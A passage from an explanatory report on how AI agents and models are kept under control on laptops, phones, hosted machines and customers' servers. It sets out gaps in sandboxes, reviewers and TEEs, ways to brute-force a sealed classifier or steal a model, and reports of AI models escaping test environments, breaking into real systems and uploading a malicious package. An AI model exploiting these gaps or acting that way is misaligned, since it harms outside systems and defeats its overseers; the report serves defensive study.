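The provider also can't be sure that the local checks are on, because the laptop's owner controls the program that describes them in the prompt.

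### Permission prompts

The simplest local check is to require the user's approval before the agent acts. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer must approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. This protects the developer if they read each request before approving it.

Users may often approve an agent's permission prompts without reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August, users were rejecting only 3 percent. The approval rate alone doesn't prove much, since most of the actions a coding agent proposes are harmless. What users do when they can avoid being asked is better evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that a quarter of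 interactive sessions started in the mode that skips the prompts, and that 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told the program not to ask again.

The user can change the agent's permission mode at any time with a keystroke. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, from one that allows little more than reading files to bypassPermissions, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Even in bypassPermissions, deny rules still block specific actions, and the program still asks before running a command that would delete something critical, such as the home directory. But users can turn off that prompt too, and can delete any deny rule they wrote themselves.

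### The sandbox

A sandbox limits what a command can do once it is running. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code enforces these limits through the operating system, using Seatbelt on a Mac and a program called bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project's folder. Its network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, and Claude Code prompts the developer the first time a command needs to reach a new site. Any program the command starts is under the same limits.

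This would stop the build.py script. Whatever the script is for, the operating system would block its connection to the stranger's website because nobody has approved that site.

The default settings leave some large gaps:

- Commands can read nearly the whole computer, including the files where developers keep passwords for cloud services and keys for logging in to other machines.
- The proxy goes by the site name that the command supplies and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. A hostile program can exploit this by naming an approved site and reaching a different one with the same hosting company. It can also simply publish the data on an approved site, such as GitHub.
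- The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, under the permission rules alone. When the agent controls the screen, it does so on the user's real desktop.

The sandbox also fails open by default. If a Linux machine lacks the necessary packages, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless it is set to refuse. GitLab, a platform where companies store and build software, uses Anthropic's sandbox program for its own agents. When the sandbox couldn't start, GitLab also ran the job without it and logged a warning. It has since added a setting that makes such jobs fail. GitLab says this setting can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own software image, because GitLab looks for the sandbox program by name and the image could contain a different program with that name.

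A sandbox protects the laptop's owner and anyone whose data is on it. It can also protect outsiders, since an agent that can't reach a company's servers can't break into them. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from editing its settings files, so the agent can't loosen its limits that way, but the owner can still edit those files in any text editor.

When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent may propose running it again outside the sandbox. The user must approve this, so the protection then depends on how carefully the user reads permission prompts. An employer can remove this option.

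### Settings from an employer

On a company laptop, the employer owns the device and the developer only uses it. Both products let the employer set rules that override the developer's. For example, three managed settings in Claude Code turn the sandbox on, prevent the program from starting without it, and make the program ignore the model's requests to run commands outside it. An employer can also disable bypassPermissions, auto mode or both.

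How firmly these rules hold depends on the type of setting. Claude Code uses the employer's value for an on/off setting and ignores the developer's, but for a list it combines the two. According to the University of Vermont's guide to the product, users can't undo a managed rule that denies a tool access to a file, but they can widen what sandboxed commands may read, because allowed paths override denied ones. A separate setting prevents users from widening access this way, but no setting lets the employer stop developers from adding to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

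*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company applies such rules to its own engineers. They can't run Codex without a sandbox. Codex uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages for web searches, can't visit some sites (including pastebin.com, where anyone can post text), and needs approval to visit unfamiliar ones. Engineers must log in through the company's workspace, so their activity appears in its compliance logs. Codex can also export a record of prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When the security software on a laptop raises an alarm, an AI system uses these logs to work out what the engineer asked for and what the agent did, then sends its analysis to the security team.

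This is close to the most favourable case, because OpenAI is the operator, the employer and the owner of the laptops. Elsewhere, the employer chooses the rules and the provider can't require them. The rules also work only if developers lack administrator rights or don't use them to edit the managed settings, and many developers need those rights for their work. A developer who dislikes the managed agent can install another, unless the company controls what software runs on its laptops or which model providers the laptops can reach.

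### Automatic review of actions

Since people approve nearly everything, both companies now let a model do much of the approving. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for several subscription plans in August 2026, and recent versions of the program start in it for interactive sessions generally. By default, the classifier trusts only the project's folder and the online repositories linked to it, so it may block a routine upload to the company's own storage until somebody adds that storage to the trusted list. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

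Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. The program sends the planned action and the recent context to a second agent, which can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

The reviewing model uses tokens, the units in which providers measure a model's work, so it evidently runs where the main model runs. But the program on the laptop sends the action for review and applies the result, so either the owner or the employer can turn the review off by changing the mode.

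The evidence on how well the classifier works is mixed. In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reported much worse results from a stress test of an earlier version in April. Across 128 scenarios in which it was unclear what the user had authorised, the classifier missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. It missed many of these because the agent made its changes by editing files, which the classifier didn't review.

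These results can both be right, because a classifier can do better than a tired developer and still provide poor protection. Anthropic compared the classifier with people who approve almost everything, while the April test used deliberately ambiguous cases, which are hard for anyone.

### Why owners need to change the tool

Anthropic could lock all of these settings, but that would make Claude Code much less useful. Docker, a common program for running software in containers, doesn't work in the sandbox. Some tools for managing cloud servers fail their security checks there, and others need to write to folders outside the project. Anthropic's documentation tells developers how to make an exception for each. The exceptions a project needs depend on what the developer is building, so no provider could list them in advance for every project.

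Turning off all approval prompts is sometimes reasonable. A developer loses little by doing so if the agent runs in a disposable virtual machine that contains no passwords and cannot reach anything important.

Locking the settings would also do little to stop a dishonest owner, who can already type any of these commands by hand or, because Codex CLI is open source, build a copy without the checks. The owner depends on the provider's computers for the model's skill at finding a flaw in a server or writing an exploit, so a check against misuse belongs there, where the provider can refuse the request. The checks on the laptop count as protection under the secret-switch test from the first section, because an owner who turns them off mainly endangers their own files and accounts.

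### A reviewer small enough for a phone

Automatic review sends the provider information about each action. With a coding agent, this adds little to what the provider already receives, but a phone agent works from screenshots. A reviewer in the cloud would get a picture of every screen the agent visits, including payments, private messages and medical records. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a reviewer that runs on the phone, both to keep this information private and to avoid the delay of sending every action to a server.

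A small model that reviews an agent's actions on a phone can consider only a short history, so it may miss older evidence that an action is wrong. Suppose a user asks the agent to send money to someone whose number is in a WhatsApp message. The agent reads the number at step 2 but selects a different recipient at step 6. The reviewer's history covers at most three earlier steps, so it no longer includes the message.

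MobileGrail deals with this by keeping a running note of what the user has authorised, including details like that number, and which tasks the agent has finished. It keeps a separate list of instructions that only appeared on the screen, so that those in a malicious advertisement aren't recorded as the user's. At step 6, the reviewer can check the recipient against the note and see that it doesn't match.

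It then makes two decisions. It labels an action "unsafe" only if the action itself does the harm, which in this example is the tap on Confirm at step 9. It may "block" as early as step 6 and must do so by step 9. Earlier systems had a single label, and if their designers applied it to early warning signs, such as opening a payment app, the system learned to block honest payments as well.

To train the reviewer, Zhang and colleagues built an environment of 32 apps, of which 22 were imitations. The software behind each app recorded what every action changed, so they knew which step had done the damage. A large model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote example judgments for 21,605 steps. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the timing of the blocks:

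- At a harmful step, the reviewer earned 2 points for blocking and lost 2 for allowing.
- In the window before a harmful step, it gained and lost nothing either way.
- At any other step, it earned 1 point for allowing and lost 1 for blocking.

Separate points rewarded the right choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

The main test paired each of 210 attacks with a harmless case in which the agent performed the same operation with the user's permission. Nine of the apps hadn't appeared in training.

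| Reviewer | Harmful steps recognised and blocked | Attacks blocked too early | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Small model before training | 64.5% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail after reinforcement learning | 76.2% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Compressed version for the phone | 71.4% | 6.6% | 14.3% |

The last row matters because the phone measurements come from a version without the reinforcement learning. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite processor, that version took a median of 4.7 seconds to review each action and used 3.67 GiB of memory. Gemini took 5.1 seconds over the network, so running the review on the phone was no slower. It would still add about a minute and a half to a task of 20 actions.

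Interruptions were probably more frequent in the test than they would be in everyday use, because the harmless counterparts to the harmful steps were all sensitive operations, such as payments or unlocking a car. The miss rate is harder to excuse, because the phone version let through 19 percent of harmful steps and the cloud model 3.4 percent. A user who chooses the phone version for privacy therefore gets more than five times as many missed harmful steps.

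A second test used the stronger version of MobileGrail to review a working agent on 110 tasks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Partial successes rose from 12 to 18, since an attack that the reviewer stops halfway counts as partial. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48, because the reviewer explains each block and the agent can then return to what the user wanted. But a better agent, GPT-6-Luna, completed 67 tasks without any reviewer, and only two attacks on it fully succeeded, so improving the agent may help more than adding a reviewer.

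The privacy argument is also weaker than it seems, because the agent in this test had 27 billion parameters and would hardly fit on a phone. In ordinary use, such an agent would run on a server and receive the screenshots anyway. A local reviewer still helps by not sending them to a second recipient, but they stay private only if the agent runs on the phone too.

### Giving the agent a hosted computer

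A provider that wants to control the checks can move the agent off the user's computer. OpenAI did this with dots, always-on personal agents launched on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), this computer is a protected workspace, and a separate check takes place before the dot acts. The user can add rules about which actions need approval, but doesn't administer the machine and can't switch off its isolation.

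Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that a dot can log in to websites with the user's saved passwords without exposing the passwords to the model. When it looks for useful work in the background, its tools are read-only, so it can't send messages or change anything in an app. The user can open the dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing.

Running a dot on an isolated cloud computer removes most of the risk to the user's own files, but not the risk to their accounts. Dots can work with more than 4,000 apps, and a dot that sends the wrong invoice sends it from the user's real account. Isolation doesn't prevent this, because the dot has permission to use the account. Only the approval rules and the separate check guard against such mistakes, and they have the same weaknesses as permission prompts and automatic review on a laptop.

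The user also gives up some privacy and control, because work that could have stayed on a home computer now runs on OpenAI's computers. People who want the agent to use programs or files on their own PC can connect the PC to the dot, which can then control it. Those actions again take place on a machine that OpenAI doesn't control.

OpenAI protects its internal use of persistent agents in a similar way. It combines sandboxing and automatic review with trusted control services, a separate identity for each agent and logs of what the agents do.

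### When the operator's own walls fail

Moving an agent to the operator's computers helps only if the operator isolates it correctly. In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their isolation had failed.

Anthropic examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. It had been testing how well Claude models could attack computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet, and the models broke into real systems belonging to others. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour.

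The two safeguards in these tests, network isolation and the model's own caution, weren't independent. A model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back, so the tests relied heavily on isolation. When the isolation failed, the model's caution was less useful because it had been falsely told it was in a simulation.

In a more determined escape at OpenAI, a group of agents broke through the company's research infrastructure and into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). They combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown software flaws and passwords leaked online. OpenAI rebuilt its test environments to work offline and had its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports escapes from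 hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that the company had meant to isolate from each other.

These incidents don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do such things. NVIDIA points out in its summary of the reports that the agents worked on long tasks with reduced safeguards in the model. But the isolation failed even though the operators controlled the machines, wanted it to work, and had far more expertise than most customers. The failures therefore had little to do with the usual problem of a hostile device owner. An employer that sets up a sandbox for a few hundred developers should expect to make similar mistakes.

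### A watchdog on a separate chip

NVIDIA (2026) presented its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September as a response to these escapes. The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in an isolated environment and limits its access to files, networks and other resources. Sentry is a second check that runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a network processor in the same server as the agent. The processor has its own software and doesn't depend on the server's operating system. Out-of-band enforcement means a check like this, which runs on separate hardware or a separate path from the system it restrains.

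In NVIDIA's reference design, the chip sits on the server's only path to the AI model. This is a good place for a check, because the agent program can't decide on its next step without the model. In *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA (2026) describes how it works:

1. The agent's traffic goes through a gateway on the chip, which decrypts it and compares each request with the organisation's rules.
2. Other software on the chip inspects the server's memory to see what is actually running, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account.
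3. Sentry combines the two. For example, it can allow a request only if it comes from an approved and unaltered program.
4. If an agent crosses a boundary, Sentry can cut it off within milliseconds. The chip keeps a record in which later tampering would show.

This design meets two of Anderson's requirements better than a sandbox on a laptop does. An agent that takes over the whole server still can't alter the software on the chip, and it can reach the model only through the chip. The second protection depends on the wiring, because an agent on a server with another route to the internet may find a different model there. Unexpected routes were part of the trouble that summer. A laptop has Wi-Fi and can connect through the owner's phone, so it would be hard to guarantee that the chip was the only path even if it were available for laptops. Sentry needs supported hardware, and NVIDIA built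 the design for data centres.

The organisation that runs the servers controls the chip. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains that the platform keeps agents within limits set by the organisations that use them. A bank that runs agents in its own data centre would write the rules, and its administrators could relax them or use a server without the chip. Sentry therefore protects the bank from its agents and from malware on the server, but it doesn't let Anthropic or OpenAI restrain the bank. To do that, the provider would need remote attestation of the chip's software and rules, and would have to refuse service without it.

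The chip can decrypt the connection between the agent and the model, but it still can't read files the agent encrypts before sending or model reasoning the provider returns in encrypted form. This matters because one of NVIDIA's principles for the platform is to give agents more authority as their reasoning becomes more visible.

Harmful actions that the rules allow are a larger problem. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* notes that Sentry enforces boundaries set in advance and can't prevent every harmful behaviour. If an agent has permission to change the payroll database, an access rule allows ruinous changes as well as correct ones. NVIDIA adds AI models that look for unusual behaviour in the agent's communications, but like any classifier, they can make mistakes.

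An experiment with MobileGrail gives some idea of how hard such cases are. Zhang and colleagues tested the reviewer on 35 pairs of identical actions, one with the user's permission and one without. The reviewer blocked only the unauthorised action in 22 pairs. Without its note of what the user had authorised, it did so in only 7.

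## Sealed processing in the cloud and on customers' servers

Confidential inference means running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) so that the machine's administrators can't see the user's data, the model, or both. AI companies use it for two opposite purposes. In a private AI cloud, the provider owns the servers and seals them so its own staff can't read what users send. On a customer's server, the provider seals the model so the customer can't copy it or remove its safety checks.

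Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent goals, and one system can serve either or both. Both are difficult because a model needs full access to the prompt and to its own weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate an answer. Methods of computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, so the prompt and weights have to exist unencrypted somewhere, and the TEE makes that place as small as possible.

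| | Private AI cloud | Model on a customer's server |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the machine | Provider, or a cloud company it rents from | Customer |
| What the TEE hides | Prompts and answers | The model's weights |
| From whom | Provider's staff | Customer's administrators |
| Who checks the attestation | User's device | Provider's key server |
| What the checker withholds if it fails | The prompt | The key to the model |

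### Private AI clouds

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Meta previewed Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google followed with Private AI Compute that November. Cloud processing was most awkward for WhatsApp, because its end-to-end encryption keeps messages from Meta, but a server has to read messages to summarise them. According to Engadget's *Meta has a plan to bring AI to WhatsApp chats*, Meta promised that neither it nor WhatsApp would see the messages.

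Suppose somebody asks Meta's AI about a worrying symptom in Incognito Chat, a feature that Meta launched on 13 May 2026 and built on Private Processing. Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026) and Code Like Girl's *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?*, which a former WhatsApp engineer wrote, describe the main parts of the system:

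1. An anonymous credential confirms that the request comes from a real WhatsApp account without identifying the account.
2. Before the phone sends anything sensitive, the server presents an attestation, which includes the server's public key and a fingerprint of its software. The phone checks it.
3. The phone encrypts the question for that server. The request goes through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the user's internet address.
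4. The question is in plain text only inside the TEE, where the model answers it. Meta's other systems carry the traffic but can't inspect it.
5. The servers keep no log of the conversation.

The relay also makes it hard for a Meta engineer who broke into one server to steer a particular person's questions to it, because nobody at Meta knows who sent which question.

A language model runs mostly on a graphics processor (GPU), so the protection has to cover that chip as well as the main processor. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that Meta uses AMD's SEV-SNP technology for the main processor and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a working example from Stanford's Hazy Research, the user's computer requests proof from both chips that they are genuine and in confidential mode before it sends a message. Some designs instead attach an ordinary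 GPU to a protected main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure, because the data then travels between the chips unencrypted.

Some information still leaves the TEE. When Incognito Chat searches the web, the query passes through Meta's systems to an outside search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and says it doesn't link the queries to the user. But a query that short can still name a rare disease and a small town, which together might identify the user.

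Checking a design on paper is easier than checking the running system. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found several flaws that broke its privacy model. Meta has since patched them all. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that TEEs "aren't a silver bullet", because any input that the attestation doesn't measure can give an attacker a way in. One flaw was that the attestation contained no fresh number from the phone, so an attacker who had extracted a key from one server could have replayed that server's old attestation indefinitely.

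The auditors also objected that outsiders couldn't rebuild Meta's software from source code and get the same fingerprint. Without that, a user's phone can confirm that the server runs the program Meta approved, but nobody outside Meta can confirm what that program does. By the end of 2025, Meta had only partly fixed this. Apple publishes its server software for researchers to inspect, and an iPhone refuses to send data to a server whose software isn't in Apple's public log. However, Apple's builds weren't fully reproducible either. Google's system is the hardest of the three to verify. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, points out that Google keeps the source code closed and offers no compiled program for inspection.

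OpenAI is the latest company to test sealed processing, with a feature called Private Inference that keeps prompts and answers encrypted except inside attested hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026, two months after the company first presented the feature. OpenAI lists it as an alpha, an early test version. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* adds that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the technical design, the customers, a launch date or a price, so outsiders can't yet judge it as they can WhatsApp's. In a job advertisement, OpenAI says it aims to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI" in ChatGPT, its programming interface and future consumer devices.

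Anthropic is further behind, at least in public. When it published its report with Pattern Labs in June 2025, it called the work a sketch and said it was too early to predict which products might result.

### Safety checks behind the seal

Sealing the servers also stops the provider's ordinary safety monitors from seeing prompts and answers. The simplest remedy is to put a safety classifier inside the TEE with the model, where it can read the prompt and block the answer without showing either to staff. Meta does something like this in WhatsApp, where a separate sealed model checks whether message summaries meet the company's standards. This works well in a private cloud because the provider controls the servers and has no reason to remove a check it wants.

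Detecting misuse that builds up over several conversations is much harder. The software needs earlier requests to compare with the new one, and Incognito Chat keeps none. It also uses anonymous credentials, so there is no account to link evidence to. Each request therefore counts, in the calculation from the section on hosted models, as coming from a separate account that can't be connected to the others.

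The missing records also make accidents harder to investigate. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, supports keeping people's questions private but told the BBC that users place "a great deal of trust in the AI not to lead users astray". If Incognito Chat gives someone dangerous medical advice, no log exists to support a complaint or an investigation. The user could take a screenshot, but few would think to do so before the harm is done.

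OpenAI pairs Private Inference with Private Safety Processing, which analyses related requests in storage that the customer controls. This arrangement suits a bank with a cloud account and a security team to read the alerts, but a person with a phone has neither. OpenAI said in late 2025 that its future privacy features for ChatGPT would still let automated systems pass serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers.

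Any such exception lets some content out of the TEE, and users need a way to know how much. Attestation can help if the rules for reporting are part of the measured program, because the provider then can't widen them without changing the fingerprint. But if the program loads its rules from a separate, unmeasured file, the provider can change what is reported without changing the attestation.

### Sending a model to a customer's server

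Some customers want to run the model in their own building. A hospital may have to keep its records on site, and a factory may need answers faster than a distant server can give them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the provider's concern that the customer's administrators could inspect, copy or steal a model that was expensive to build. They could also run it without its safety classifier.

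Attested key release deals with this by sending the customer a locked model and releasing the key only to approved software. It builds on the attestation exchange in the first section. With a safety classifier added, delivery to a hospital would go like this:

1. The provider encrypts the model's weights with one key, and encrypts that key with a second one that stays on the provider's key server. It sends the hospital the encrypted weights, the encrypted first key, the safety classifier and a loader, the program that will run them. The loader contains no secrets, so the hospital can inspect it and satisfy itself that it doesn't send patients' records anywhere.
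2. The hospital starts the loader in a TEE on its own server, which sends the key server an attestation and a temporary public key.
3. The key server compares the attestation with the provider's policy. A careful policy would require an approved version of the loader and the classifier, up-to-date firmware, a GPU in confidential mode, and debugging features switched off.
4. If everything matches, the key server decrypts the first key and sends it back, encrypted so that only the program inside that TEE can open it.
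5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE. It then passes every request through the classifier before the model sees it, and every answer through the classifier before it leaves.

If a hospital administrator deletes the classifier from the loader, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the hospital is left with an encrypted file that it can't use.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to release the key and decrypt the model, but their design has no safety classifier. They recommend a generic loader that can run many models. If a classifier were added, the loader's fingerprint would be the same whether it had loaded the real classifier or a dummy that approves everything. So the loader's measured code would have to include a hash of the classifier's weights and settings, and start the model only if the files on disk match that hash.

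The provider also has to keep the policy up to date. Suppose it discovers a flaw in version 3 of the loader and replaces it with version 4. A dishonest customer can keep a copy of version 3, start it in a real TEE and request the key with a valid attestation. To prevent this, the provider has to remove version 3 from the approved list and make sure version 4 cannot share its key with version 3. Hardware flaws cause the same problem, but the provider then depends on the chip maker to identify the machines that are still sound. According to the timeline on Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable platforms in 2022 still counted as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

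Where to put the key server is another difficult choice:

- The provider can use a cloud company's key service. This is convenient, but anyone who steals an administrator's password can edit the policy and decrypt the model, and the cloud company could technically do so as well.
- The provider can build and run its own key server. That removes the cloud company from the arrangement, but the provider has to protect the keys and check attestations correctly, which is hard engineering.
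- The key server can run inside the same TEE as the model, so that the key never leaves it. A RAND report on protecting weights in effect requires this for the most dangerous models.

Keeping the key inside the TEE is poorly suited to a customer's server, because the decision to release the key would then be made in the customer's building. The provider would lose the ability to refuse release remotely, which is its main power over the customer. A key server on the provider's premises seems the best of the three options for this purpose.

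After step 5, the provider can refuse to release another key but can't revoke one it has already released, so the model stays in the TEE's memory until the machine stops. The loader could require a signed renewal from the provider every day and shut down if none arrives. It would have to take the date from the provider's message, since the customer controls the server's clock. A hospital whose internet connection is down for more than a day would then be unable to use the model.

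### What Proof-of-Guardrail proves

Proof-of-Guardrail, the system by Jin and colleagues introduced in the first section, runs a safety check inside a TEE. They tested it on a Telegram bot built with the open-source program OpenClaw and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Users could ask for the proof in the chat.

The delays were tolerable for a chatbot, which took 2.8 seconds to write a response instead of about 2. A second guardrail, a fact-checker called Loki that looks up each claim on the web, took 20 seconds instead of 16. The user's computer checked the finished proof in 5 milliseconds.

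Jin and colleagues say developers shouldn't advertise this as proof of safety, since a guardrail can run exactly as declared and still let harmful output through. Loki was more accurate than the content filter, but it still missed 19 percent of the false answers, and about three in ten of its alarms were wrong. Jin and colleagues also describe an example of deliberate abuse, in which the developer of a financial news agent finds a way past the guardrail and the agent gives misleading advice with a valid proof attached.

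Jin and colleagues also warn that the developer's private agent runs in the same TEE as the guardrail, and nobody measures it. If the agent can run commands there, it might switch the guardrail off. They suggest letting the developer supply only written instructions for the agent, not executable code. The same restriction would make sense on customers' servers, where customers will want to add their own tools and settings to the model.

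The proof also covers only what runs inside the TEE. In the experiments, the sealed program called outside services for every model, including the one behind the content filter. The proof therefore shows that the program called the filter's service, but users have to trust that the service ran the right model. A provider that ships its classifier to the customer's server avoids this problem because the classifier also runs inside the TEE, but the TEE then needs enough memory to hold it.

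A sealed classifier on a customer's server has an extra weakness, because the customer can attack it in private for as long as they like. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each reworded version of a forbidden request has a chance *p* of 1 in 10,000 of getting past the classifier, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 30,000 attempts, this comes to 95 percent. At one attempt a second, they would take a little over eight hours. If the model were hosted, the provider would see tens of thousands of blocked requests from one account within hours, but if it ran on the hospital's server, the provider would see none of them. The 95 percent figure treats attempts as independent. In practice, rewordings of a bad idea tend to fail for the same reason, which lowers the figure, but an attacker who learns from each failure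 raises it.

The loader could count blocked requests and shut down after, say, fifty. A customer could reset the count by restarting the machine, but every restart needs a new key from the provider, and the provider would notice a server requesting one every few minutes. This gives the provider a little of the visibility it has when it hosts the model.

### Why physical possession matters

TEEs were designed mainly to withstand hostile software. In the Proof-of-Guardrail test, Amazon owned the machine, and the agent's developer could reach it only through software. A customer with the server on site can also open it and reach the memory chips and the connections between components, which lie outside the processor.

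Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the industry's definition of the goal, which is to make an attack no longer "economically or logically viable". Three academic studies published in September and October 2025 showed how cheap a physical attack could be. Researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and elsewhere presented Battering RAM. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented WireTap and later, with the company Synkhronix, TEE.fail. All three attacks required physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

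| Study | Cost of equipment | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4 |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key that an Intel SGX server with DDR4 memory uses to sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Extended such attacks to newer servers with DDR5 memory, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and undermined attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs |

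The chip makers didn't dispute the findings. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind fall outside what their products are meant to prevent, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA said physical controls can reduce the risk. These answers are reasonable for a cloud company that secures its own servers, but they are of little help to a model provider whose customer controls physical access to the hardware.

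Stealing the signing key does the most damage to attested key release. With that key, a customer can sign a false statement that the approved loader is running in a sound TEE, when an ordinary program is running instead. The provider's key server verifies the signature and releases the model's key. The customer then has the unencrypted weights, with no classifier attached, and can copy them to any machine. If the provider later discovers the fraud, it can stop accepting attestations from the customer's server, but it can't get the weights back.

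Private clouds are less exposed to physical attacks by outsiders. An outsider has to get into a guarded building, and even then sees only the requests that happen to reach the compromised server. Apple also checks the hardware by taking X-ray and optical images of its circuit boards during manufacture and comparing them with reference images, and it repeats the check on a sample of servers in use. But the provider of a private cloud has physical possession of the servers, and the TEE is supposed to keep the provider out. Meta has the engineers and the access to carry out such an attack on its own servers. It would have to do so deliberately, involve a number of employees and risk their telling somebody. That is a real deterrent, but it falls well short of making the data impossible to read.

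The studies therefore weaken the case for using customers' servers much more than the case for using the cloud. The customer has unlimited time alone with the machine, a single theft can't be undone, and the weights of a leading model are worth vastly more than $1,000. The RAND report's two highest security levels, which it recommends for models with dangerous capabilities, call for TEEs that protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude these attacks from what their TEEs are meant to stop, so a provider shouldn't send such a model to a customer's building relying only on those TEEs. TEEs may still be worth using for a weaker model, whose theft would cost money but endanger nobody, because most customers are honest and breaking in would breach their contract.

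A cloud company's data centre is often a good compromise. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes a TEE as separating who runs a chip from who secures it. When the server is in a third party's building, the customer can have the machine to itself and administer the software around the TEE, but has no physical access to the hardware. Both sides then have to trust the cloud company. A hospital that has to keep its records on its own premises can't use this option.

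### The dispute over encrypted messages

Privacy groups have criticized private AI clouds mainly for their use in messaging. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, start from end-to-end encryption, which mathematically guarantees that the company carrying users' messages can't read them. They worry less about AI features that run entirely on the phone, but they doubt that a TEE solves the problem when the phone sends messages to a company's server for processing.

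*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, the blog post that introduces an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes confidential cloud computing as built on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and argues that anyone who wants AI in a private chat should run it locally. The hardware studies support this. Unlike encryption between two phones, which protects messages even if Meta turns hostile, a TEE in Meta's data centre protects them only if Meta doesn't tamper with its own hardware.

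Consent is a separate problem. The EFF wants AI built into phones to stay out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in, and an accessible way to turn such features off. But in a group chat, one member who asks for a summary sends everyone else's messages to the server. Attestation does not alert the other members or let them refuse.

Supporters compare private clouds with ordinary chatbots, whose providers store conversations and can read them. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* cites the lawsuit in which *The New York Times* sought users' ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI, and says some people may never ask about a symptom for fear that somebody will see the question. It argues that providers' promises aren't enough and that privacy for AI conversations needs a technical basis. *Trustworthy privacy for AI* argues that Apple could open Private Cloud Compute to outside developers without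 adding much to the risks people already accept when they give an app access to their data.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each side compares sealed processing with. For a summary of WhatsApp messages, the critics are right, because Meta had no access to those messages before and the TEE creates a new place where they exist in plain text. A question to a chatbot has to reach a server anyway, unless the user has a good enough model at home, so sealing the server is an improvement even if a determined insider could still break in. OpenAI's Private Inference is like the chatbot case, because OpenAI's customers already send their prompts to servers where its systems can read them.

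## Models handed over to the user: open weights and phones

A user who doesn't trust sealed servers can avoid servers altogether by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. These files are unencrypted, unlike the models a provider might send to a hospital. The developer chooses what to release but has almost no control over it afterwards.

### What the operator loses

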